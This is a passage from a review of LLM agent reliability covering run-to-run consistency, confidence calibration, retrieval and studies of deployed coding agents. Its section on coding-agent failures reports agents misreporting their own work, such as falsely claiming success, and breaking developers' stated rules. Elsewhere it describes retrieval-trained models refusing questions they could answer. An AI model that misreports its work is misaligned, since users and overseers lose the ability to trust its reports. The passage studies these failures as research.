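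Retries carry the same danger as repeated runs. If a booking system charges the customer and then times out, a second attempt may buy a second ticket. The system can prevent this by giving each purchase an identifier and ignoring repeats. Software engineers call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. *Separating Intelligence from Execution* (2026) lists idempotency among the advantages of its fixed workflows.

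### Training an agent to agree with itself

In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a reward for agreement between runs. They ran the same task several times and compared pairs of runs step by step, using a language model to score each pair of actions 0 if they were equivalent, 1 if they contradicted each other and 0.5 otherwise. They trained a small network to predict the total disagreement still to come, giving later steps less weight. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the agent for keeping that prediction low.

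The table compares this reward with imitation of successful runs, for two sizes of Qwen-2.5 on two tests of agents that talk to a user and call tools. Each cell gives average progress on the tasks, from 0 to 1, then the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of progress across runs divided by the mean).

| Test and model | Before training | Imitation | Reward for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
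| ToolSandbox, 3B | 0.29, 0.86 | 0.33, 0.81 | 0.36, 0.43 |
| ToolSandbox, 7B | 0.56, 0.36 | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.56, 0.27 |
| τ²-bench, 3B | 0.24, 1.25 | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.33, 0.92 |
| τ²-bench, 7B | 0.31, 0.74 | 0.46, 0.72 | 0.35, 0.85 |

The reward worked well on ToolSandbox, but imitation did at least as well on τ²-bench. Each test used only eight tasks, each run eight times. The coefficient also falls when average progress rises, even if the results are just as spread out. Comparing actions directly avoids this problem. For the 7B model, disagreement between runs fell by 53% on ToolSandbox but didn't fall on τ²-bench.

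On one τ²-bench task, the training reinforced failure. Average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125, and its standard deviation fell from 0.518 to 0.354, so the runs became more alike as more of them failed. In theory, an agent could earn the full reward by giving the same useless reply every time. Abichandani and colleagues think their agent avoided this because the comparison runs came from a fairly competent agent.

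Once trained, the agent needs no extra runs, but a new kind of work may require more training. The method also compares only runs that start from the same text, so it does not directly train the agent to treat two wordings of the same request alike.

### When variety is worth keeping

If an agent has a 30% chance of success at a task, five tries include at least one success 83% of the time, but most of the five succeed only 16% of the time. An operator who can recognise a success therefore benefits from variety. Software tests can identify successes in many programming tasks, so repeated attempts solve more of them. In Mehta's experiment, agents that took four or more different routes through a hard question got it right at least once in 39% of cases. An agent forced to repeat its usual route might have missed those answers.

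Some tasks also have several good solutions. Fiction and brainstorming don't need the same result or the same actions each time. Neither does fixing a bug, as long as the tests accept good repairs and reject bad ones.

Refunds and bookings need the same result for the same request, though the agent can usually check the records in any order. Audited work also needs the same actions. Dhage's examples are credit-risk reporting and aviation checklists, where an inspector has to be able to follow the procedure even if the answer is right.

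How consistent an agent needs to be also depends on whether a person reviews its output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a programmer can reject a bad suggestion from a coding assistant. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

A developer can also have a model write several versions of a workflow, test them before release, and run only the best one for every customer. García-Carrasco and colleagues had the model write each of three workflows three times from the same records. The versions differed in size and structure, but all nine solved every test case.

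## Retrieval compared with the other remedies

If the travel agent doesn't know whether the 07:10 to Madrid still flies, retrieval can supply the missing information, while voting over its answers or rescaling its confidence can't. Tests measure how retrieval affects a model's confidence by giving it the same questions with and without documents. Many of these tests used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may handle bad documents better.

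### Search and confidence

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) report a very large gain from search. They took 300 statements from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which experts label their confidence in many findings as low, medium, high or very high. They removed the labels and asked models to guess them. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.7% right without search and 89.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 45.0% to 88.3%. Longer reasoning was no substitute for search. Flash's accuracy without search peaked at 45.0% with a small reasoning budget and fell to 35.7% with a larger one, and the model increasingly overstated the experts' certainty.

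However, the reports are public and print each label in brackets after the statement, so a model with web search could have found the statement and copied the label. Lacombe and colleagues don't mention blocking the reports. The task also concerns the experts' confidence in a statement, not the model's confidence in its own answer. The result is therefore weak evidence that search helps a model recognise its own mistakes.

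Forecasting is a better test, because no web page contains the answer yet. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for the probabilities of 150 events traded on Kalshi, an American prediction market, at five points in the life of each event's market. The search tool returned only pages from before the forecast date. A model's score was 1 minus the ratio of its Brier score to the market's, so 0 means that it forecast as well as the market price.

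Search raised every model's overall score, by 0.14 to 0.59, but lowered the score in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time. It helped all ten models on economic questions and hurt seven of them on political ones. GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market on politics without search, scoring −0.005, but fell to −0.484 with it. Each topic had only 30 markets and the researchers give no margins of error, so conclusions about differences between topics are tentative.

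Search can also make a model more confident in its remaining errors. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The model answered 15.5% correctly from memory, 34.3% when prompted to search and 43.1% after training to search. On the questions that all three versions got wrong, average stated confidence rose from 88% to 90% and then 95%. A tool for running code had the opposite effect on mathematics problems, where confidence in wrong answers fell from 97% to 89% on one test. Xuan and colleagues think that running code gives definite feedback, while search returns noisy text that makes a model overconfident.

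Overall calibration can still improve in such a case. If those figures roughly reflect the model's confidence in all its answers, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from about 72 percentage points to 52. The user gets more correct answers but less warning when the model is wrong.

### Relevant, irrelevant and false passages

The effect of retrieval depends heavily on what the search finds. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, controlled for this by choosing the passages themselves. They tested Llama on English questions and Qwen on Chinese ones, both at about 7 billion parameters. Their irrelevant passages resembled the question but didn't contain the answer. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better, for confidence based on agreement among 16 answers and for one way of asking the model to state its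 confidence.

| Passages supplied | Agreement, English | Stated, English | Agreement, Chinese | Stated, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.445 | 0.250 | 0.477 |
| Ten irrelevant | 0.192 | 0.139 | 0.261 | 0.441 |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.208 | 0.078 | 0.119 |
| One relevant, nineteen irrelevant | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.075 | 0.124 |

A single relevant passage improved all four scores, even among nineteen irrelevant ones. Irrelevant passages alone severely harmed calibration mainly for agreement and mainly in English, though Zhou and colleagues state this conclusion more generally. Stated confidence scored better with ten irrelevant passages than with none, in both languages and with all four prompts tested.

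These scores leave out questions the model refused to answer, which hides much of the harm. With ten irrelevant passages, Qwen2.5-7B refused 36% of questions, up from 3% without documents. It refused a similar share of the questions it could answer from memory. When it answered, it was right 17% of the time, down from 41%. With one relevant passage among the ten, it refused no questions and was right 86% of the time.

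False passages cause a different problem by distorting a model's confidence. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a version of Llama-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output one passage that contained the right answer and two others written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Extra passages without the answer made both models more confident, whether or not the passages were on topic. They also made confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right.

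False passages harmed calibration the most, increasing expected calibration error (ECE) by 31.6% for the first model and 35.1% for the second. Average confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone. The models picked one of the competing answers and seemed not to detect the conflict. For example, if a model states 90% confidence and false passages cut its accuracy from 85% to 55%, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 5 points to 35, but the user still sees 90%.

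### Adding calibration training to retrieval

Liu and colleagues also trained models to judge whether each passage can answer the question and whether the passages agree, and then to give an answer and a confidence figure. For training, they chose about 2,000 of a model's own responses in which these judgments were correct and the confidence best matched the outcome. The table averages their results over four models and four sets of questions.

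| Method, with the same kinds of passage | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Three answers, using the average confidence of the most common one | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Prompt with rules for handling bad passages | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Training on answers and confidence only | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Training that includes judgments of the passages (NOVA) | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Voting over three answers hardly helped, probably because all three relied on the same passages. Training on confidence figures alone didn't help on average either, so judging the passages seems to matter. But one of NOVA's rules, that the model should ignore conflicting passages and answer from memory, would suit the travel agent badly. It may work for the capital of France, but not for today's seat availability, which no model has memorised. The agent would do better to check which source is newer or more authoritative.

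Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, used reinforcement learning and let the model answer "I don't know". The reward for an answer is

2y − 1 − 0.5(c − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the average probability the model gave to the answer's tokens. With a c of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.995 and a wrong one −1.405. A wrong answer with a c of 0.3 earns −1.045. RLCR also penalises confident errors, but it uses the confidence that the model states.

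The reward for abstaining depends on how well the model does in its other attempts at the question. Suppose four attempts give an answer and only one of them is right. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, there is now an 81% chance that the model's true success rate on this question is below one half. Abstaining then earns 0.5 × (2 × 0.81 − 1), or about 0.31. If three of the four are right, abstaining earns −0.31. This teaches the model to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong.

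Training reduced ECE by an average of 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions. On Natural Questions, ECE fell from 0.318 to 0.193 for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and from 0.444 to 0.266 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Every method received the same five Wikipedia passages, so the experiment measures what training adds to retrieval. ECE covers only the questions that the model answered, and LLaMA3-8B-Instruct answered far fewer after training. The published scores imply the following results for that model on Natural Questions.

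| Method | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to abstain when unsure, no training | 27% | 37% | 36% |
| Training that rewards only right answers | 49% | 50% | Under 1% |
| CalibraRL | 27% | 12% | 61% |

CalibraRL removed about two thirds of the original model's wrong answers and almost none of its right ones. But the model trained only to be right answered nearly twice as many questions correctly. CalibraRL is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which would surely be true of flight bookings.

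Training a model to refuse can make it less accurate when the retrieved passages include the answer. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on irrelevant passages to answer "I don't know" when it lacked the knowledge. With ten irrelevant passages, the share of questions it answered correctly rose from 11% to 33%. But when one of the ten passages contained the answer, that share fell from 86% to 64%, because the model refused 23% of the questions.

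Two other combinations improved calibration. Xuan and colleagues trained search agents with 3 to 7 billion parameters on rewards like RLCR's. This cut ECE by up to 68%, and the benefit carried over from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to live web search. In *When to Trust*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) used retrieval from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. After the model answers, they have it answer again assuming it used poor facts, and once more assuming it used good facts badly. Its confidence depends on how many of the three answers agree. This method needs no training, but it triples the number of answers the model must generate.

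### Deciding when to search

Search takes time and sometimes makes answers worse, so some systems search only when the model's confidence is low. This works only if low confidence identifies the questions the model would get wrong. Suppose an agent can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without searching, and a search would fix half of the other 40. If its confidence is lowest on those 40, 40 searches produce 20 more right answers. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, 40 searches will cover only about 16 of the questions it would get wrong and fix about 8. Changing the confidence threshold doesn't help, because any threshold would pick questions at random.

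*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in medicine. It tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 500 multiple-choice questions from each of three benchmarks. The model's confidence was measured as the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely options. AUROC here measures how well that gap predicted whether the model's answer without documents was right.

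| Benchmark | Accuracy without documents | Accuracy with documents | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, medical licensing questions | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro, health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA, specialist questions | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

Retrieval added 11.2 points on the specialist questions, where confidence was no better than chance. On the other two benchmarks, confidence was informative but retrieval made little difference. Neither stated confidence nor agreement among five answers worked when tested on 200 of the specialist questions. Five methods of correcting the confidence scores reached an AUROC of at most 0.507. Rescaling scores that rank the questions randomly cannot make the ranking informative.

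On MedXpertQA itself, better confidence estimates would have avoided few searches, because the model was wrong on 85% of the questions and even with a perfect confidence signal would have searched on nearly all of them. Relying on confidence is riskier for a system that handles a mixture of questions. A developer might set the confidence threshold using routine questions, where confidence is informative, and the system would then skip searches on specialist questions that needed them. She and colleagues therefore recommend always searching unless someone has checked the model's confidence on the kind of question it will face.

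The size of the effect is uncertain. The document collection came from MedQA's training set, so a specialist collection might have helped more on MedXpertQA. The paper's counts of answers that retrieval changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong imply slightly smaller gains, 10.6 points on MedXpertQA and 1.2 on MedQA.

She and colleagues repeated the confidence test on five newer models, with 200 questions per benchmark. From MedQA to MedXpertQA, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.869 to 0.614 for Qwen3.7-Plus, from 0.842 to 0.538 for GLM-5.1 and from 0.815 to 0.532 for MiniMax-M2.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 were already near chance on MedQA, but they made only 8 and 18 errors there, too few for a reliable estimate. The paper doesn't report how much retrieval helped these five models, so the repeat confirms only that stated confidence is a poorer guide to correctness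 on specialist questions.

Lee and colleagues instead suggest searching selectively, because search made most models' political forecasts worse. The two recommendations are compatible if the developer decides when to search instead of relying on the model's confidence. The developer can test on past questions whether search helps with each topic. These tests also reflect whether the collection contains the missing answer, which even accurate confidence can't show.

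### Do shared documents make runs agree?

Giving every run the same documents should make the runs more alike. *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests how well models find research papers and organise them by topic, offers some evidence of this. When 12 models received the same papers in each of three runs, the standard deviation of their scores was at most 0.43 points on one measure and 2.07 on another. Scores varied more when agents searched for the papers themselves. However, searching also adds steps in which an agent can make different choices, so differences in the documents may not be the only cause.

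Live search results do change. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes sending 100 queries to Google twice, about a week apart, and getting noticeably different results.

A company has more control over its own document collection. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* that search over an unchanged collection can return the same results every time. When they added 1,980 documents to a collection of 7,920, about 20% of the top 50 results dropped out, and the rest stayed in the same order. The new documents made up 20% of the enlarged collection, so one would expect about that share of results to drop out if the new documents were as relevant as the old ones.

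Replacing the embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers so software can compare their meanings, had a larger effect. For the same query and documents, any two of three embedding models had only 43% to 54% of their top 50 documents in common. Upgrading the embedding model may therefore change what a company's agent reads much more than adding documents would. The study compared lists of documents, though, and different documents can still lead to the same answer.

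Even with the same documents, a model can give different answers when their order changes. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama and Qwen models five passages, one of which contained the answer, in all 120 possible orders. The models' answers varied substantially, even when the passage containing the answer came first. The researchers then trained models to prefer the right answer in every order, and to say "I don't know" when none of the passages contained it. The table shows average accuracy over three sets of questions and two search methods.

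| Model | No documents | Documents | Documents and training on their order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 34.2% | 45.7% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.1% | 48.1% | 50.3% |

Sorting the passages the same way every time would also remove this variation, and it would take almost no extra work. But if that order leads the model to misread them, it will make the same mistake in every run.

Rewording a question, like repeating a run, can change individual answers while average accuracy stays steady. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports that rewording questions barely changed the average accuracy of Qwen-2.5-3B, whether the model kept the original documents or searched again. Training the model with a reward for giving similar answers to reworded questions made its answers more consistent and more accurate.

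Average scores were similarly steady across runs in two tests of search agents. *PersonaTrail* (2026) tested Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.6-27B three times on live websites at temperature 0, and the standard deviation of their scores was at most 1.4 points. In *QRAE* (2026), a search agent solved 13.7% of the tasks in one benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points over five runs.

*RE-Searcher* (2025) ran search agents twice on the same set of questions. Agents built on Qwen2.5 answered about as many questions correctly in only one run as in both, or more. GPT-4o was much more consistent. Access to search therefore doesn't make an agent consistent if the underlying model uses it erratically.

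### Why documents seldom settle an ambiguous request

A timetable can show the travel agent that flights leave on both the 11th and the 18th, but not which date the customer meant. The timetable would be the same in either case, so reading it shouldn't change the agent's 60% estimate for the 11th.

A document helps to choose between readings only if it is more likely to exist under one of them. Suppose the agent finds a meeting in Madrid on the 18th in the customer's calendar, and such an entry is three times as likely if the customer meant the 18th as if they meant the 11th. The odds for the 11th against the 18th change from 0.6 : 0.4 to 0.6 : 1.2, so the probability of the 18th rises from 40% to 67%. Personal records can therefore partly replace a clarifying question, though in this case they still leave a one-in-three chance of a wrong booking.

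Searching may hide the ambiguity. If the agent searches only for flights on the 11th, every result will concern the 11th. Liu and colleagues found that extra passages raise confidence, so these results might make the agent surer of an interpretation it had only assumed. Su and Cardie found that models did not ask more clarifying questions when they had passages, and some asked fewer.

Liu and colleagues' experiment with false passages comes close to testing what models do when sources support different answers. The models chose one answer and stayed confident. But each question had one right answer, so the ideal response was to reject the false passages. With an ambiguous request, two sources can disagree because each is correct for a different reading. The agent should then ask the user or give both answers. A model trained to treat disagreement as a sign of bad documents might instead dismiss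 the reading the user intended.

### The remedies side by side

The table compares retrieval with the main alternatives. "Agreement training" means rewarding a model for giving similar answers or taking similar actions in different runs.

| Remedy | Effect on confidence | Effect on run-to-run variance | Effect on ambiguous requests | Main cost | Combinations tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Raises accuracy if it finds the answer; can raise confidence in errors | Adds variation when results or their order change | Can reveal readings but seldom shows which one the user meant | A search and a longer input | See the rows below |
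| Rescaling | Corrects average overconfidence; doesn't improve ranking | None | None | Cases with known outcomes | With retrieval: no gain in AUROC on specialist medical questions |
| Calibration training | Lowers ECE; improves ranking less reliably | Little direct evidence | Doesn't show what the user meant | Training on questions with known answers | With retrieval: CalibraRL and NOVA both lowered ECE |
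| Voting | Agreement gives a confidence score but misses repeated errors | Makes results more alike | Can hide a second reading | Several runs, with no irreversible actions | With retrieval: little gain in accuracy or ECE |
| Batch-invariant inference | None | Removes rounding differences only | Repeats the same guess | Slower output | With reinforcement learning: steadier training in some runs |
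| Fixed workflows | None | Remove most variation; can repeat a mistake | Can build in one reading for everyone | Writing and testing each workflow | With model calls for messy data: those steps can still vary |
| Agreement training | Can make errors look more reliable | Reduced variation in some tests | Can reinforce one reading | Training on repeated runs or reworded questions | With retrieval: more consistent and more accurate answers |
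| Clarifying questions | Remove doubt about the request but not about facts | Can reduce variation caused by vague requests | Settle the meaning if the user gives a clear reply | The user's time, and less careful checking afterwards | With retrieval but no training: models asked no more often |

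## Evidence from deployed agents and their users

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the tasks, knew the right answers and often simulated the user. Records of real use come from people doing their own work. These records help establish how often agents ask questions and how often people step in, but they rarely include the right answer.

### How often agents ask and people interrupt

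Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. It divides sessions into turns, which begin when the agent starts work and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

People with about ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without approval more often, in over 40% of sessions versus roughly 20% for newer users. Experienced users seem to have stopped approving each action and started watching for problems instead.

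In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked more questions and users interrupted it more often as tasks got harder, and the questions increased faster than the interruptions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic used Claude to classify the tasks and the reasons for each stop. The table gives the most common reasons.

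| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
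| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were explicitly about an unclear request, although offering a choice of approaches can also settle what the user wants. Anthropic takes the rise in questions on hard tasks as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty. It also acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. The rise alone doesn't show that Claude asks about the right tasks.

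*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to publish. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, and pushed back in another 45.7% by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Language models did the labelling, after the researchers had compared labels from several models and prompts with human ones.

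Baumann and colleagues write that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. This seems to contradict Anthropic, but both could be right, since an agent that asked in one turn out of ten would ask more often than its users interrupted it, but still rarely. Although users pushed back frequently, 87.5% of sessions received a success rating of at least 50 out of 100.

### How often unclear requests cause trouble

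In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what developers objected to in 20,574 sessions. Of these, 5,785 came from SWE-chat, so the two studies aren't independent. They used GPT-5.4 to find breakdowns that had led the developer to correct or criticise the agent. A second pass removed almost half of the breakdowns because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining cases and judged 93% genuine.

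The agent misread what the developer wanted in 27% of the breakdowns. GPT-5.4 labeled a missing detail in the request as the cause of 44% of those misreadings, or about 12% of all breakdowns. In one case, a developer who wanted separate pages asked for pagination, and the agent built a page that scrolls endlessly. The 12% is rough because GPT-5.4's cause labels matched the experts' in only 72% of a test sample.

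In a larger share of breakdowns, 38%, the agent broke a rule that the developer had stated. Better clarifying questions would prevent few of these, because the agent already had the information. In 23%, the agent misreported its own work, for example by wrongly reporting success. This resembles the travel agent's claim to be "95% sure", except that the coding agent gave no number. Breakdowns became less common over time, but the share that involved misreporting grew.

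Most breakdowns created extra work for the developer and reduced their trust, but about 90% did no irreversible damage. Anthropic similarly estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, which is about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some indirect evidence on whether clearer instructions lead to better results, drawn from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task. Among novices, 15% of sessions ended in success backed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% among users rated intermediate or higher.

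Precise instructions were one of the signals of expertise, so they may explain part of the difference. However, Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert. Anthropic adjusted for the type and estimated value of the work, but this doesn't rule out that possibility.

### What users say about unreliability

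Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports on interviews with 80,508 people in 159 countries. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude that asked set questions and follow-ups. One question was whether AI could develop in ways that went against what the person wanted or valued. Claude then sorted the answers into categories, and one answer could fall into several.

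Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3% and loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. The category included invented facts, false citations and the work of checking answers. It did not separate overconfidence from inconsistency or misread requests, so the survey can't show which of these bothers people most.

Anthropic counted remarks from anywhere in the interview and found that 37% of people said unreliability made AI a poor aid to decisions. Of those people, 79% had seen the problem themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers mentioned direct experience of it.

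The respondents were active users of one company's product, and people who had given up on it were unlikely to take part. The general public may have different priorities. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that the most common fear was job loss, which 64% shared. The two studies also used different methods, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

### How people read a model's confidence

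Even a well-calibrated agent helps its user only if the user can act on what it reports. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the confidence of three models, all now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini), with the confidence of people reading their explanations. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who saw only the explanations reached 0.59 to 0.60, little better than chance.

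Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Wording also strongly affected trust, with people trusting "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less and "I am not sure" least. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's trust was better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

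Their own answers to multiple-choice questions did not improve, though. People gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who are warned that an answer is doubtful may still not know the right one. The travel agent's customer can correct a mistake more easily because they know which Friday they meant.

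The same words can also have different effects in different languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) found that GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English. But bilingual participants were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than its English translation, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra hedging. The paper also reports that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. An agent that writes "Your flight is booked" may therefore seem more reliable than one that adds "definitely".

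#### Does a more detailed display help?

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways of displaying uncertainty. The 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on four of them. Participants could also follow links or search the web.

| Uncertainty shown | Correct answers | Agreed with the model | Confidence in own answer, out of 5 |
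|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 67.4% | 4.25 |
| One score for the whole response | 61.7% | 65.7% | 4.09 |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 64.6% | 66.9% | 3.96 |
| Highlighting of uncertain words | 64.8% | 73.0% | 4.16 |

None of the uncertainty displays significantly changed accuracy. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more often. People followed links on 32% of questions when they saw a score for each reasoning step, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty display. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. More accurate scores might work better. Villavicencio and colleagues didn't select for accuracy, because they wanted to test displays like those in current use. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found that highlighting lowered people's opinion of the model.

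A specific warning, such as "I assumed you meant the 11th", may prompt more corrections than a general one, such as "I am 80% confident". After the experiment on clarifying questions, Zheng and colleagues pointed out the planted mistakes and asked people whether they had noticed them. People who had noticed a specific mistake had accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who had only suspected that something was wrong had accepted it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). These groupings rely on people's memories of what they noticed, which may be unreliable.

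#### Learning from experience

People may need feedback to learn which assistants to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a series of reasoning questions with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. The first two experiments used GPT-4.5. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to follow a reliable assistant more often than an unreliable one (67% of the time against 21%). Without that feedback, they followed the unreliable one 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%.

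The researchers had told the assistant to be persuasive, so users may find an ordinary agent's mistakes easier to resist. But how quickly users get feedback also depends on the kind of work. A programmer can run tests within minutes, while a traveller may not discover a wrong date until they reach the airport.

### What customers can control and record

When a company's agent starts behaving differently, the company needs to know what else has changed. With some newer models, the temperature setting has no effect or token probabilities are unavailable, so the company may have to rely on keeping the same model version and good records.

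Customers can sometimes request a dated version of a model, which should keep a later release from replacing it unnoticed. This works only until the developer withdraws that version. Jones and colleagues used "gpt-4.5-preview-2025-02-27", which OpenAI has since retired, so nobody can repeat the experiment on it.

If a general model name is switched to a new model without notice, the change can look like run-to-run variance. Suppose the old model always books the 11th and the new one always books the 18th. An engineer who pools five runs from before the change with five from after will see an even split and may conclude that the agent chooses at random, although each model is consistent.

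The change shows in the order of the runs. If nothing has changed, ten runs with five bookings for each date can occur in 252 equally likely orders. Only two of these put all of one date before all of the other, so the chance of such a split is 2/252, or 0.8%. Such a split would still not prove that the model had changed, because a new prompt or a different search result could have the same effect.

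To tell these apart, the company has to save the model version, settings, full prompt and tool results with every run. Claude Code supports OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does. A company that builds its own agent can't rely on the provider to reconstruct its runs, since Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests to its public interface into one session. More than two thirds of the sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed came from a published source that didn't record which model was in use.

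### Errors that leave no trace in the logs

People who share their sessions may not be typical users, and Baumann and colleagues describe those in their study as early adopters. The average success rating was 73.2 out of 100, but they calculate that the true average would be 65.9 if a tenth of all sessions had been abandoned, gone unrecorded and deserved a rating of 0. Most of this evidence also comes from software work, where users can test the results more easily than most people who book travel or ask for medical advice.

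Outsiders can't check the company studies in detail, because the conversations are private. Anthropic's own researchers couldn't read the underlying data for the study of autonomy and relied on Claude to classify Claude's behaviour. They checked the classifications against internal data where they could. Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the estimate that people were involved in 73% of actions is probably too high.

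The most serious gap is that logs record users' complaints rather than the agent's errors. Tang and colleagues could not count the times a developer rejected or repaired the agent's work without saying so. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that conversations reveal little about people's private beliefs and later decisions. Errors that the user believes are therefore the least likely to appear in the logs.

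Suppose the travel agent books the wrong Friday for 40 of 1,000 customers, and ten of them notice during the conversation. The recorded error rate is then 1%, while the true rate is 4%. If a friendlier confirmation message leads only five to notice, the recorded rate will halve even though the agent makes just as many wrong bookings. To estimate the true rate, the company could ask a random sample of 400 customers after their trips whether the date was right. It should expect to find about 16 wrong bookings, which would place the rate between roughly 2% and 6%.
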